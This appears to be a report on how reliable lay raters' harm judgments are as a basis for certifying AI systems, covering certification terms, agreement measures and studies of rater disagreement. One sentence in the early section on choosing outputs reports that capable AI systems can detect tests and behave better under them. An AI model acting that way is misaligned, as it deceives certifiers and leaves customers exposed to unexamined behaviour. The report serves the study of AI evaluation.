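# How reliable are non-expert harm judgments as a basis for certifying AI systems?

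## What would it mean to certify an AI system on people's judgments of harm?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. Buyers depend on it when they cannot check quality themselves, as with food safety or the handling of personal data. Researchers and non-profit organisations now propose certificates for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Such a certificate could be based on human judgment, with people reading a system's text or looking at its images and saying which outputs are harmful. The harms range from insults and discrimination to dangerous medical advice and help with violence.

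A harm judgment may come from a specialist, such as a toxicologist reading answers about poisons, or from a lay rater, who has no professional training in the harm concerned. Many lay raters are crowdworkers, whom researchers and companies hire online. A lay panel is a group of lay raters whose answers are combined into one verdict. Most of what researchers know about lay raters' consistency comes from the labelling of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, where the results did not decide whether anything was certified.

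The case for certifying AI systems is partly economic. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to AI. If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested system from a less carefully tested one with the same marketing, they discount every claim equally, and the careful firm cannot recover what it spent on testing. The paper also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public, and 55% of the AI experts surveyed, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. An outside body with no stake in the sale could tell buyers which systems were carefully tested. Whether ordinary people could supply the evidence for a certificate depends first on what it certifies.

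### Certification, evaluation and audit

The vocabulary of certification comes from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines certification as "third-party attestation". Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet specified requirements. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A company that vouches for its own system makes a declaration, not a certification. Accreditation is a similar statement about the certifier's competence.

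An evaluation is only a measurement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them. A research group that reports a chatbot's harmful answers to 3% of its test prompts has evaluated the chatbot but not certified it, because nobody stated beforehand what rate was acceptable and nobody has signed a verdict. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page makes the comparison with a blood test, which identifies a characteristic but does not settle what follows from it.

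An audit is a wider inquiry, which in the ISO/IEC sense means gathering relevant information about an object and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of leading AI companies to see training processes, governance records and other non-public material, and to interview staff. Usage varies, however, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, keep "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after release, and use "assurance" for an examination that also covers how an organisation built the system. On either usage, an audit can end in findings and recommendations, without a pass or a fail.

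People who rate outputs therefore supply an evaluation, and the certifier has to add the stated requirement, a review of the evidence, the decision and the signature. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an inspector may check an object against detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", against general ones. A lay rater can often check a detailed requirement such as "does not give out a private person's home address", but "is not harmful" is a general one, and on this wording it calls for the professional judgment that lay raters by definition lack. A certifier could instead treat the ratings as a test, which measures a characteristic by a fixed procedure. The characteristic would be the share of outputs that a panel of a certain size, recruited in a certain way, marks as harmful. The certificate would then be easier to support, but it would describe only how the panel responded,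 and other evidence would be needed to connect that response with harm.

Relying on people with first-hand experience of a system can also make certification less independent, because those people are often its users and a third party has no user interest. A certifier that hires users as raters can presumably remain a third party. But the more a scheme relies on the users' verdict, the closer it comes to second-party assessment, the kind that purchasers and consumer groups carry out.

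### From one output to a certificate

Certifying a system on people's judgments of harm starts with someone choosing which outputs people will judge. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. They classed 170 of them as tests of risks that the designers already knew about and had written triggers for. Raters cannot flag an output that the sample does not contain. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that capable systems can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour, so the outputs a certifier collects may be better than those customers get. Raters who see one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many, since a companion chatbot's replies may each look kind but do damage after a user has received two hundred of them.

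Next a person reads the output and rates it. That person may misunderstand the question, miss a slur in an unfamiliar dialect, or not know that the advice is dangerous. Working conditions also affect ratings. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement between people who label text, notes that flat pay per task rewards speed over accuracy. Tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Some raters are also stricter than others and consistently call more outputs harmful.

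Then someone has to combine several ratings into a panel verdict, by vote, by average or through discussion. The choice of rule can determine the verdict. If two of five raters call an output harmful, it passes under a majority vote but fails under a rule that two flags are enough. If those two are the only panel members from the group that the output insults, the choice also determines whether that group's judgment prevails. Another panel from the same pool might also have split differently, which is the problem of panel reliability.

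The measured rate of harm is the share of a system's outputs that the panel judges harmful. When harm is rare, this rate depends mainly on how the panel treats harmless outputs, and even a small error rate on those can distort it greatly. For example, if 2% of a system's outputs are truly harmful, the panel might catch 80% of those but also flag 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 outputs, it would flag 16 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise only to 8%.

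A single rate also hides how severe the harm is. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or only on a binary proportion, such as harmful versus harmless, so a crude joke counts the same as usable instructions for poisoning someone. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A test rate also doesn't show how often users will meet the harm. To estimate that, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of test prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%), but the estimated exposure was about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hate or toxicity.

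Finally, the certifier needs a pass mark, the measured rate of harm above which it refuses the certificate. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, requires at least 90% of the sampled outputs of a generative AI service to be free of 31 listed types of risk. In its reference method, people check the outputs for at least 1,000 test questions, software such as keyword filters and classifiers does the same for at least 1,000, and the service must reach 90% on both checks. Even if the people judge every output correctly, a service that fails on 11% of a large question bank will still pass the manual check about one time in six if the questions are drawn at random.

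A certificate can become outdated after it is issued because companies change their models, the software around them and the instructions they run on. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. ISO/IEC's vocabulary provides for repeated checks after certification, and for suspending or withdrawing the statement. If a scheme is based on human ratings, raters have to do another round of reading for each repeated check.

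### Why a certifier might want lay raters, and why it might not

Lay raters cost less than specialists and are far more numerous, which matters when a certificate needs thousands of ratings in several languages. Companies have already turned to the public to find faults. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) lists Twitter's 2021 "bias bounty", which invited outsiders to examine the company's image-cropping algorithm, and open platforms where anyone can submit prompts and flag harmful outputs. The reasons it gives for involving the public are that expert-led testing does not scale, has blind spots about context and leaves little room for the public. Some tools also reduce how much each person has to label. With IndieLabel, a non-expert labels a small subset of outputs and an algorithm predicts how that person would label the rest of the dataset.

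The cost argument has weakened because a certifier can now ask another AI model to do the rating. James reports that models can match or exceed human reliability on several dimensions of text quality, though they risk repeating systematic biases. In a case from Singapore's assurance pilot, published by the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the testers found a language model viable as a judge but unreliable without additional safeguards. A certifier still needs human ratings to check the model against, and James recommends using a diverse group of people, but it may need only enough ratings for that check.

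Legitimacy is a better reason to certify a system on people's judgments of harm. Harm is partly a matter of values, so a certificate that a system is acceptable to the public is hard to justify if no member of the public took part. Few AI practitioners involve the public at present. In the survey of practitioners in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% said that they had involved it. Similarly, 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, and 11% said that they had involved those people.

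People who have experienced a harm may also notice what others miss. In the workshops behind *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), teachers in Hawai'i examined AI-generated pictures for bias. One teacher said an image was "definitely not a picture of a Hawaiian classroom", and added that somebody in Kansas might well accept it as one. This is good evidence that outsiders can lack local knowledge, but weaker evidence for lay panels as certifiers usually imagine them, because a panel of crowdworkers recruited at large would consist mostly of outsiders like the viewer in Kansas. Even among the teachers, those who were Native Hawaiian or had lived in Hawai'i for a long time were better placed to recognise harms than recent arrivals from the mainland. Recruiting lay people therefore does not ensure first-hand knowledge unless the certifier knows whose knowledge the harm in question calls for.

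Lay raters cannot recognize some harms without training. A person who knows no chemistry cannot tell whether a synthesis route would work, and a person with no medical background may find a wrong dose reasonable. Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors have deep expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Much of what they want examined, such as information security and decisions inside the company, never appears in an output. Lay ratings could therefore cover at most the part of a certificate that concerns what users see.

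### Whether any scheme works this way now

No certification scheme in force appears to rest on lay judgments alone. In the broadest check, Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the IEEE's CertifAIEd programme and a consumer-facing mark, the Digital Trust Label. They found that the people whom AI affects most have the least voice in these instruments. On stakeholder legitimacy, they rated seven "partial" and two "none". Only UNESCO's recommendation, with its participatory impact assessment, earned "strong", and even it does not turn community input into a measure that a certifier could apply. The ten were chosen for variety and omit newer schemes such as AIUC-1 and the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, so the finding that no scheme rests on lay judgments alone is provisional.

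Proposals for certification also rely mainly on experts. Kim and colleagues designed their framework for experts in assurance, auditing or governance, with interviews of a system's stakeholders as one source of evidence. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) derives six criteria and 18 sub-criteria from interviews with 14 experts, 12 of them from industry. Lay people have a larger role in *WeAudit* (2025), a system in which 45 ordinary users spent three weeks looking for bias in image generators and 84 crowdworkers then verified their reports. Its purpose is to find problems for developers to fix. This is easier than certifying a system, because finding one real fault is a success even if users miss many others, while a certificate also depends on what they miss.

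The Chinese standard comes closest in form to a lay certification scheme, because people's judgments of outputs count directly toward a numerical threshold. However, its list of risks, which opens with incitement to subvert state power, comes from the authorities rather than from the readers' own sense of harm. The manual check is used alongside a technical one. The test method does not call for lay readers or specify how many people must read each answer or how closely they must agree. The standard also supports the filing and registration of services, not certification.

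### Reliability, validity and the measures of agreement

A measurement is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives similar results. It is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. The scale is reliable if it shows the same weight each time someone steps on it. If it is always five pounds off, it is still reliable but less valid than an accurate scale. Someone who uses it to measure height will get consistent readings of the wrong thing. The post adds that reliability limits validity, because a scale whose readings jump about at random measures nothing well.

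Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different people give the same output the same harm rating, and intra-rater reliability is how consistently one person repeats a rating on a second occasion. Neither establishes validity, since a panel may agree completely that a wrong dose is harmless. James also notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than careless work. To check validity, a certifier needs an outside reference, usually expert ratings. But experts disagree too, so the blog recommends comparing lay and expert ratings while allowing for the disagreement within each group. In this method, called *cross-replication reliability*, an analyst compares every lay rating with every expert rating of the same item and corrects for chance agreement. Dividing the result by the square root of the product of the two groups' reliabilities gives an estimate of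 how closely the combined lay ratings track the combined expert ratings.

The simplest measure of reliability is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label alike. It flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other. In the blog's example, two people decide whether a picture shows a guitar by each rolling a die, answering yes on a six and no otherwise. They agree 72% of the time without looking at a single picture. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

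κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

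Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 outputs as harmful, and 5 of the flags fall on the same outputs. Both raters flag 5 outputs, each flags 5 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100. By chance both would flag an output 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, which makes 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The same 90% can conceal very different performances, depending on how common the flags are:

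| Outputs each rater flags, of 100 | Flags in common | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the raters have not agreed on a single harmful output. Certifiers would mostly work near the bottom of this table, because a system that is nearly ready for certification should seldom produce harm. A scheme that reported only percent agreement could look excellent even if its raters had no shared idea of what harm is. Kappa's sensitivity to rare labels is also a drawback, because kappa can be low when raters agree on nearly everything. James mentions alternatives, such as Gwet's AC1, that change less as labels become rare. Neither kappa nor AC1 is much use without a table showing which outputs each rater flagged.

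Cohen's kappa applies to two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups but requires the same number of ratings for every item. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even when some people did not rate some items, as usually happens with crowdworkers. It can also count a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" as larger than one between "mild" and "moderate". For two raters and two labels, alpha is close to kappa, at 0.45 in the worked example.

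The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits ratings on a numerical scale, such as harm from 0 to 100. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs, rather than from differences between raters or random noise. If outputs account for 60% of the variation, rater severity for 10% and noise for 30%, the ICC is 0.60. Some versions leave out rater severity, because a strict rater and a lenient one may still rank the outputs alike. The ICC in this example then rises to 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67. That version is wrong for a fixed pass mark, because a strict panel can fail a system that a lenient panel passes, even if both rank the outputs identically. Versions for the average of several raters also give higher values than those for a single rater, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

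Researchers use several thresholds for reliability. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between about 0.67 and 0.80. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 counts as poor, and James notes that medical and psychometric researchers often require more than 0.75 to call reliability strong. Many authors describe kappa values with labels such as "fair", "moderate" and "substantial", which James says are not universally accepted. Some of the researchers James cites reject fixed cut-offs for subjective tasks and would rather repeat the rating exercise and compare the results.

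Nobody derived any of these numbers for certification. Researchers use them to decide whether a set of labels is good enough to analyse, and the numbers do not translate directly into the risk of a wrong certificate. The two raters in the worked example have a kappa of only 0.44 and agree on just 5 of the 15 outputs that either flagged. Yet both report a harm rate of 10%, so they would return the same verdict under any pass mark. If one rater instead flags 10 outputs and the other flags the same 10 plus two more, they agree on 98% of the outputs and their kappa is 0.90, above every threshold in use. But their harm rates are now 10% and 12%, so with a pass mark of 11% the first rater passes the system and the second fails it.

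## How far do ordinary raters agree about what is harmful?

Ordinary raters agree about harmful text far more often than chance, but less than researchers usually want before they rely on the labels. In recent datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, agreement coefficients mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.65, below the 0.67 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Many of these raters were also better prepared than members of the public on a certifier's panel would be. Some were crowdworkers, but others were students or experienced labellers whom researchers had trained for the task.

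### Toxic comments and hate speech

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the most detailed recent study of this question, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to identify hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments from the accounts of six political parties. Workers judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed them negatively, and a comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. In a pilot, six workers labelled the same 200 comments, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.49. In the main round, three of the six labelled each of 950 comments, and alpha was 0.43. Over both rounds and a short qualification test, two workers who labelled the same comment agreed on whether it was anti-immigrant 80% of the time.

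These figures probably overstate how much the workers agreed. Hakimi and colleagues started with eight workers and dismissed two after the qualification test. One had failed the attention checks, while the other had passed them but disagreed too often with the rest on the second question. Removing a dissenter raises the coefficient whether or not the dissenter was wrong. Even among the six who stayed, one pair had a kappa of 0.74 in the pilot and another only 0.32. An earlier group of ten workers, who answered one question instead of two, had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175.

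Raters with more preparation agree somewhat more. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, hired six undergraduates in computer science or data science to label social media posts and machine-written text, and trained them in three rounds. The students' alpha for whether a text was toxic was 0.56, and the paper cites 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64 for earlier toxicity datasets. Evkoski, Pelicon and colleagues (2021), in *Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech*, used ten trained annotators who had worked on several hate speech projects. They sorted Slovenian tweets into four classes, from acceptable to violent, with an alpha of 0.60.

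Some reported figures are much higher. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one hate speech study with a Cohen's kappa of 0.982, and notes that simple yes-or-no schemes typically give higher scores than complex ones. It also notes that many hate speech studies report no agreement score. If researchers are more likely to publish good scores than bad ones, the published range overstates agreement.

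### Answers from AI systems

Studies of chatbot answers come closer to what a certifier would do, and the best-documented one gives a similar figure. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) collected three independent labels for each of 1,725 pairs of a user's prompt and a model's response. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused the request, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. The annotators thus agreed least about response harm, which is the judgment a certifier needs. In a separate check, the language model GPT-4 also matched the annotators' majority least often on response harm, at 82% of items, compared with 92% for prompt harm and 95% for refusal.

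The harms of AI agents, which act through software tools, may be easier to spot. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators scored agents' runs from 0 to 3. Two annotators gave the same score for the risk of the agent's tool use 91.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for helpfulness. These are raw percentages, so agreement on risk may be high because most runs earned the same score. Counting adjacent scores as agreement raises the figure for helpfulness to 68.2%, but the figure for risk only to 91.7%. So when two annotators disagreed about risk, they were almost always at least two points apart. Presumably one saw a danger that the other missed or dismissed, and an average of their scores would represent neither view.

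Raters agree far less when they have to predict harm. For *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers foresee harms from AI applications, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. Their average weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. They were judging descriptions of possible harms, so the result doesn't show that people are this inconsistent about actual outputs. It is still a reason for certifiers to be cautious about asking lay raters to grade severity instead of only flagging harm.

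Among the recent studies, raters agreed most about visible physical danger. In *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026), three people rated the risk in 820 video segments on a scale from 0 to 4. The segments came from 180 clips, most of which showed accidents. The raters' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75.

| Task | Raters | Number of raters | Coefficient | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
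| Hostility to immigrants, German TikTok, one question | Crowdworkers | 10 | Fleiss' kappa 0.175 | Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same, two questions, pilot | Crowdworkers | 6 per comment | Alpha 0.49 | Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 |
| The same, two questions, main round | Crowdworkers | 3 per comment, from the same 6 | Alpha 0.43 | Hakimi and colleagues, 2026 |
| Toxicity of posts and machine-written text | Trained undergraduates | 6 | Alpha 0.56 | Atil and colleagues, 2025 |
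| Hate speech in Slovenian tweets, four classes | Trained, experienced annotators | 2 per tweet, from 10 | Alpha 0.60 | Evkoski and colleagues, 2021 |
| Harm in prompts to a chatbot | Independent annotators | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 | Rao and colleagues, 2024 |
| Harm in a chatbot's responses | Independent annotators | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa 0.50 | Rao and colleagues, 2024 |
| Likelihood of possible harms from AI applications | Recruited raters | 3 per harm, from 7 | Weighted kappa 0.14 | *Farsight*, 2024 |
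| Severity of the same harms | Recruited raters | 3 per harm, from 7 | Weighted kappa 0.09 | *Farsight*, 2024 |
| Physical danger in video clips | Recruited raters | 3 | Alpha 0.75 | *Same Clip, Different Moment*, 2026 |

Agreement is also low among specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers about mental health had ICCs between 0.09 and 0.30. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians had an ICC of 0.31.

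Some evaluations that resemble certification reveal little about how far raters agree. *AILuminate* (2025), the public benchmark that grades AI systems, uses a group of specialised language models to rate the responses, and people rate only a small percentage to check the models' accuracy. Disagreement among those people would limit how well they can check the models. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), 17 pairs of graduate students ranked chatbot answers by harmfulness, but each pair settled on a joint ranking, so nobody can calculate how far the students agreed. A certifier that wants to report reliability has to record each person's rating before any discussion.

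Raters also need a way to say that they don't know. In a pilot evaluation by the US standards institute (NIST, 2025), expert annotators judged whether a chatbot had broken its rules, for example by giving away the plot of a television series. They chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgments, or 15%. If the form had offered only yes and no, they would have had to guess in those cases, and some of the guesses would have agreed by chance.

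### Where the disagreement gathers

Agreement depends heavily on how clear the case is. In the TikTok data, two workers agreed on between 56% and 69% of comments about violent crime, border control, asylum and Islam, but on more than 90% of comments that cheered on the far-right party AfD or expressed rejection. The contested topics had only 10 to 20 comments each, so their percentages are imprecise. *BabelSafe* (2026), a larger test in 13 language settings, found a similar pattern. Crowdworkers were given a written safety rule and judged whether each item broke it. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for plain queries and 72.6% for chatbot responses that the researchers had designed to be borderline. A language model had produced those labels, so some of the mismatches may be the model's errors.

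A certifier would probably see more of these borderline cases than the averages suggest, because developers remove the blatant failures first, leaving the disputed outputs on which raters are least consistent. The measured rate of harm is also a count of harmful labels, which are less certain than acceptable ones. In the TikTok pilot, all six workers agreed on 63% of the comments that the majority considered acceptable, but on only 30% of those that the majority considered anti-immigrant.

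Raters agree more on what a text is about than on whether it is hostile. The TikTok workers' alpha was between 0.57 and 0.59 for whether a comment referred to immigrants, but between 0.43 and 0.49 for whether it portrayed them negatively. All six thought that a comment saying "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. The students whom Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau trained had an alpha of 0.66 for which social group a text targeted, 0.10 higher than their alpha for toxicity.

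People can agree fairly well on whether a text is positive or negative, but they agree less on whether it is hateful. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators who relabelled existing datasets had an alpha of 0.71 for sentiment and 0.68 for an author's stance on a topic, but 0.52 for hate speech, even though they were using the United Nations' definition of hate speech and could consult other posts by the same author. They disagreed about where negative speech becomes hateful, and raters who judge harm for a certifier have to draw the same kind of line.

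Some people consistently draw that boundary lower than others. Of the six TikTok workers, the strictest labelled 34% of the same 200 pilot comments anti-immigrant and the most lenient 15.5%. With a limit of 20%, the strictest worker would have failed the source of those comments and the most lenient would have passed it. Strictness also varied with the subject. Over all the comments that each worker labelled, the strictest flagged 65% of those about welfare and economic competition, compared with 18% to 33% for the other five, but was no stricter than they were about comments cheering on the AfD. A certifier therefore cannot correct for a strict rater by subtracting a fixed amount from every rate.

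A single annotator can lower the agreement of a whole group. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators agreed on 62% of items about whether a text stigmatised mental illness. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement dropped to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The drop doesn't show who was right, because agreement would have fallen just as far if the newcomer had noticed real stigma that the others had learned to overlook.

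Raters' agreement about physical danger and about offence differs less than the alpha coefficients suggest. The alpha of 0.75 for video clips is far above the TikTok figures, but when the viewers only had to decide whether a moment called for a warning, two of them agreed 81.9% of the time, barely more than the 80% for TikTok comments. For a yes-or-no question, 81.9% agreement cannot give an alpha above about 0.64, which it reaches when half of the answers are yes. Part of the 0.75 comes from the five-point scale, on which a 3 against a 4 counts as a small disagreement. People may still agree more about danger than about offence, but one study with three viewers is weak evidence for this, and it covers only dangers that a lay person can see.

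### The same person on another day

Some of the disagreement between raters arises because the same person can judge the same item differently at different times. Researchers seldom measure this inconsistency. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (*Consistency is Key*, 2023) searched more than 80,000 publications on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier answers. Only one of the 56 concerned abusive language. Practitioners also seem to measure this consistency rarely, since very few of those interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported doing so.

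Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four tasks, including identifying offensive language, and to label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people completed everything. On offensive language, they repeated their own answer 74.4% of the time, while two different people agreed 68.3% of the time. A previous study of hate speech, with a similar interval and the same recruitment platform, had found self-agreement of 74.5%. A few careless workers do not explain the result, because even the most consistent person repeated only 81.5% of answers across the four tasks. However, the researchers had picked items that divided earlier annotators, so their percentages describe hard cases.

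The Slovenian project gives a better idea of how consistently experienced annotators can label a broad sample. Its annotators were trained and had worked on several such projects. Evkoski and colleagues gave about one tweet in ten to the same annotator twice. On these 5,981 tweets, the annotators repeated their own label 88% of the time (alpha = 0.79). Different annotators agreed on 79% of tweets (alpha = 0.60).

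Self-agreement puts a ceiling on agreement between people. Suppose that rater *i* would flag a particular output with probability pᵢ each time it came up, and rater *j* with probability pⱼ. If the answers are independent, rater *i* gives the same answer twice with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)², and the two raters give the same answer as each other with probability pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ). Subtracting the second expression from the average self-agreement of the two raters leaves:

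average self-agreement − agreement between the raters = (pᵢ − pⱼ)²

Two raters cannot be expected to agree with each other more often than they agree, on average, with their own repeated judgments. For example, if one rater would flag an output nine times in ten and the other five times in ten, they agree with themselves 82% and 50% of the time, which averages 66%, but with each other only 50% of the time. The 16-point gap equals the square of the difference between their flagging rates (0.4² = 0.16), so it can't be negative.

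The same reasoning roughly separates wavering from lasting differences of opinion. On offensive language, the crowdworkers disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with themselves 25.6%, so wavering could account for about four-fifths of the disagreement. For the Slovenian annotators, the figures are 21% and 12%, so wavering could account for a little over half. Both shares are approximate, because people may remember their first answer or change their minds for good reasons. A larger panel averages out wavering, but lasting differences of opinion still make the result depend on whom the certifier recruits.

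A certifier that checks its raters by having them rate items twice should leave a long gap between the two ratings, because raters may otherwise remember their first answer. Of the 56 publications that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 gave too little information to work out the gap, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two studies that varied the gap found that raters were less consistent when it was longer.

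Repeated ratings are less useful for explaining why people disagree. Abercrombie and colleagues expected disagreement to reflect differences of opinion when raters stuck to their own earlier ratings, and ambiguity in the item when they changed them. But when two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels predicted neither agreement between raters nor each rater's consistency over time. The two researchers also agreed little with each other, with a kappa of 0.26 for the offensive-language items.

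### How the choice of items changes the coefficient

The same raters can produce a high or a low agreement coefficient depending on how many of the outputs they read are harmful. Suppose two raters each flag 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the outputs are harmful, the raters agree on 79% of all outputs and their kappa is 0.58. If 5% are harmful, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.33. If 2% are harmful, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.18. Percent agreement rises and kappa falls by more than two-thirds, although the raters' ability is the same in all three cases.

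The TikTok comments show that alpha can be low even when workers usually agree. On the 22 comments about Afghanistan, Syria and Turkey, two workers agreed 87.3% of the time and alpha was 0.73. On the 12 comments of simple rejection, they agreed 91.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.03 because nearly all the labels were the same. Neither alpha is precise with so few comments, but on the 108 comments that cheered on the AfD, agreement was 95.1% and alpha was still only 0.50.

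Researchers usually build datasets with far more harmful material than a certifier would meet. Nearly 48% of the texts that Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau had people label were toxic. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to reduce about 278,000 comments to the 26,000 that concerned immigration, then drew a sample in which another model had labelled about 40% anti-immigrant. By majority vote, crowdworkers gave that label to about 22% of the comments that had several raters. A high share of harmful material is useful for training and testing software, which needs plenty of both harmful and harmless examples. But it also means that raters who reach a kappa or alpha of 0.5 on such a dataset could score much lower on outputs from a system that is nearly ready for a certificate.

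Selection can also lower the coefficient. Researchers will find less agreement than in a random sample if they choose items because earlier raters disagreed about them, as Abercrombie and colleagues did, or write responses that fall close to the edge of a rule. The figures in the table therefore do not rank tasks or raters, and the difference between 0.43 and 0.56 may be due as much to the texts as to the raters. Comparisons are safer within one project, where the same people judged the same items, as when annotators agreed more about a chatbot's refusals than about the harm in its responses. Even there, the share of yes answers can differ between the two questions.

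To learn how well its own raters agree, a certifier has to test them on outputs from the kind of system it will certify. A random sample would show how consistent the raters are at the rate of harm the certificate concerns, but it might contain few harmful outputs. A second sample with more suspected failures would show whether the raters recognise the same harms. The certifier would need to report agreement separately for each sample, along with the share of outputs each rater flagged.

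## Does the verdict depend on who the raters are?

Two panels of careful, consistent raters can reach different verdicts on the same AI system because their members see harm differently. Traits such as age, gender and education explain only a small part of the variation in how people rate harm. But when an output divides people almost evenly, a small difference between two groups can change the majority vote. A certifier then has to decide whose judgments count, and whether to treat the disagreement as an error or a finding.

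### How much a rater's background explains

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, asked 100 crowdworkers in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm), assuming the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer. They gave raters a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as an example of 100, and told them to follow their own values in between. To find prompts that divide people, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from innocent to plainly harmful, and chose mostly from the middle of that range. One of the most disputed prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents.

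Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in the ratings. Prompts about crime, self-harm or harm to children scored higher, while those associated with psychological or social harm scored lower. The raters' traits explained 2.3%, and 6.9% when the analysis also included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, as did heavy users of social media. Men, more educated people and more liberal people gave lower ratings. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no significant effect of their own, although race slightly changed how people rated some subjects, such as harm to children.

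The 2.3% share makes the effect of traits look smaller than it is, because variance is a squared quantity. The square root of 0.023 is about 0.15, so the scores that traits predict typically differ from the average by about 0.15 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. A rater whose traits predict a score that far above average would differ by about 0.3 standard deviations from one whose traits predict a score equally far below it. With combinations of traits, the gap would be about 0.5 standard deviations.

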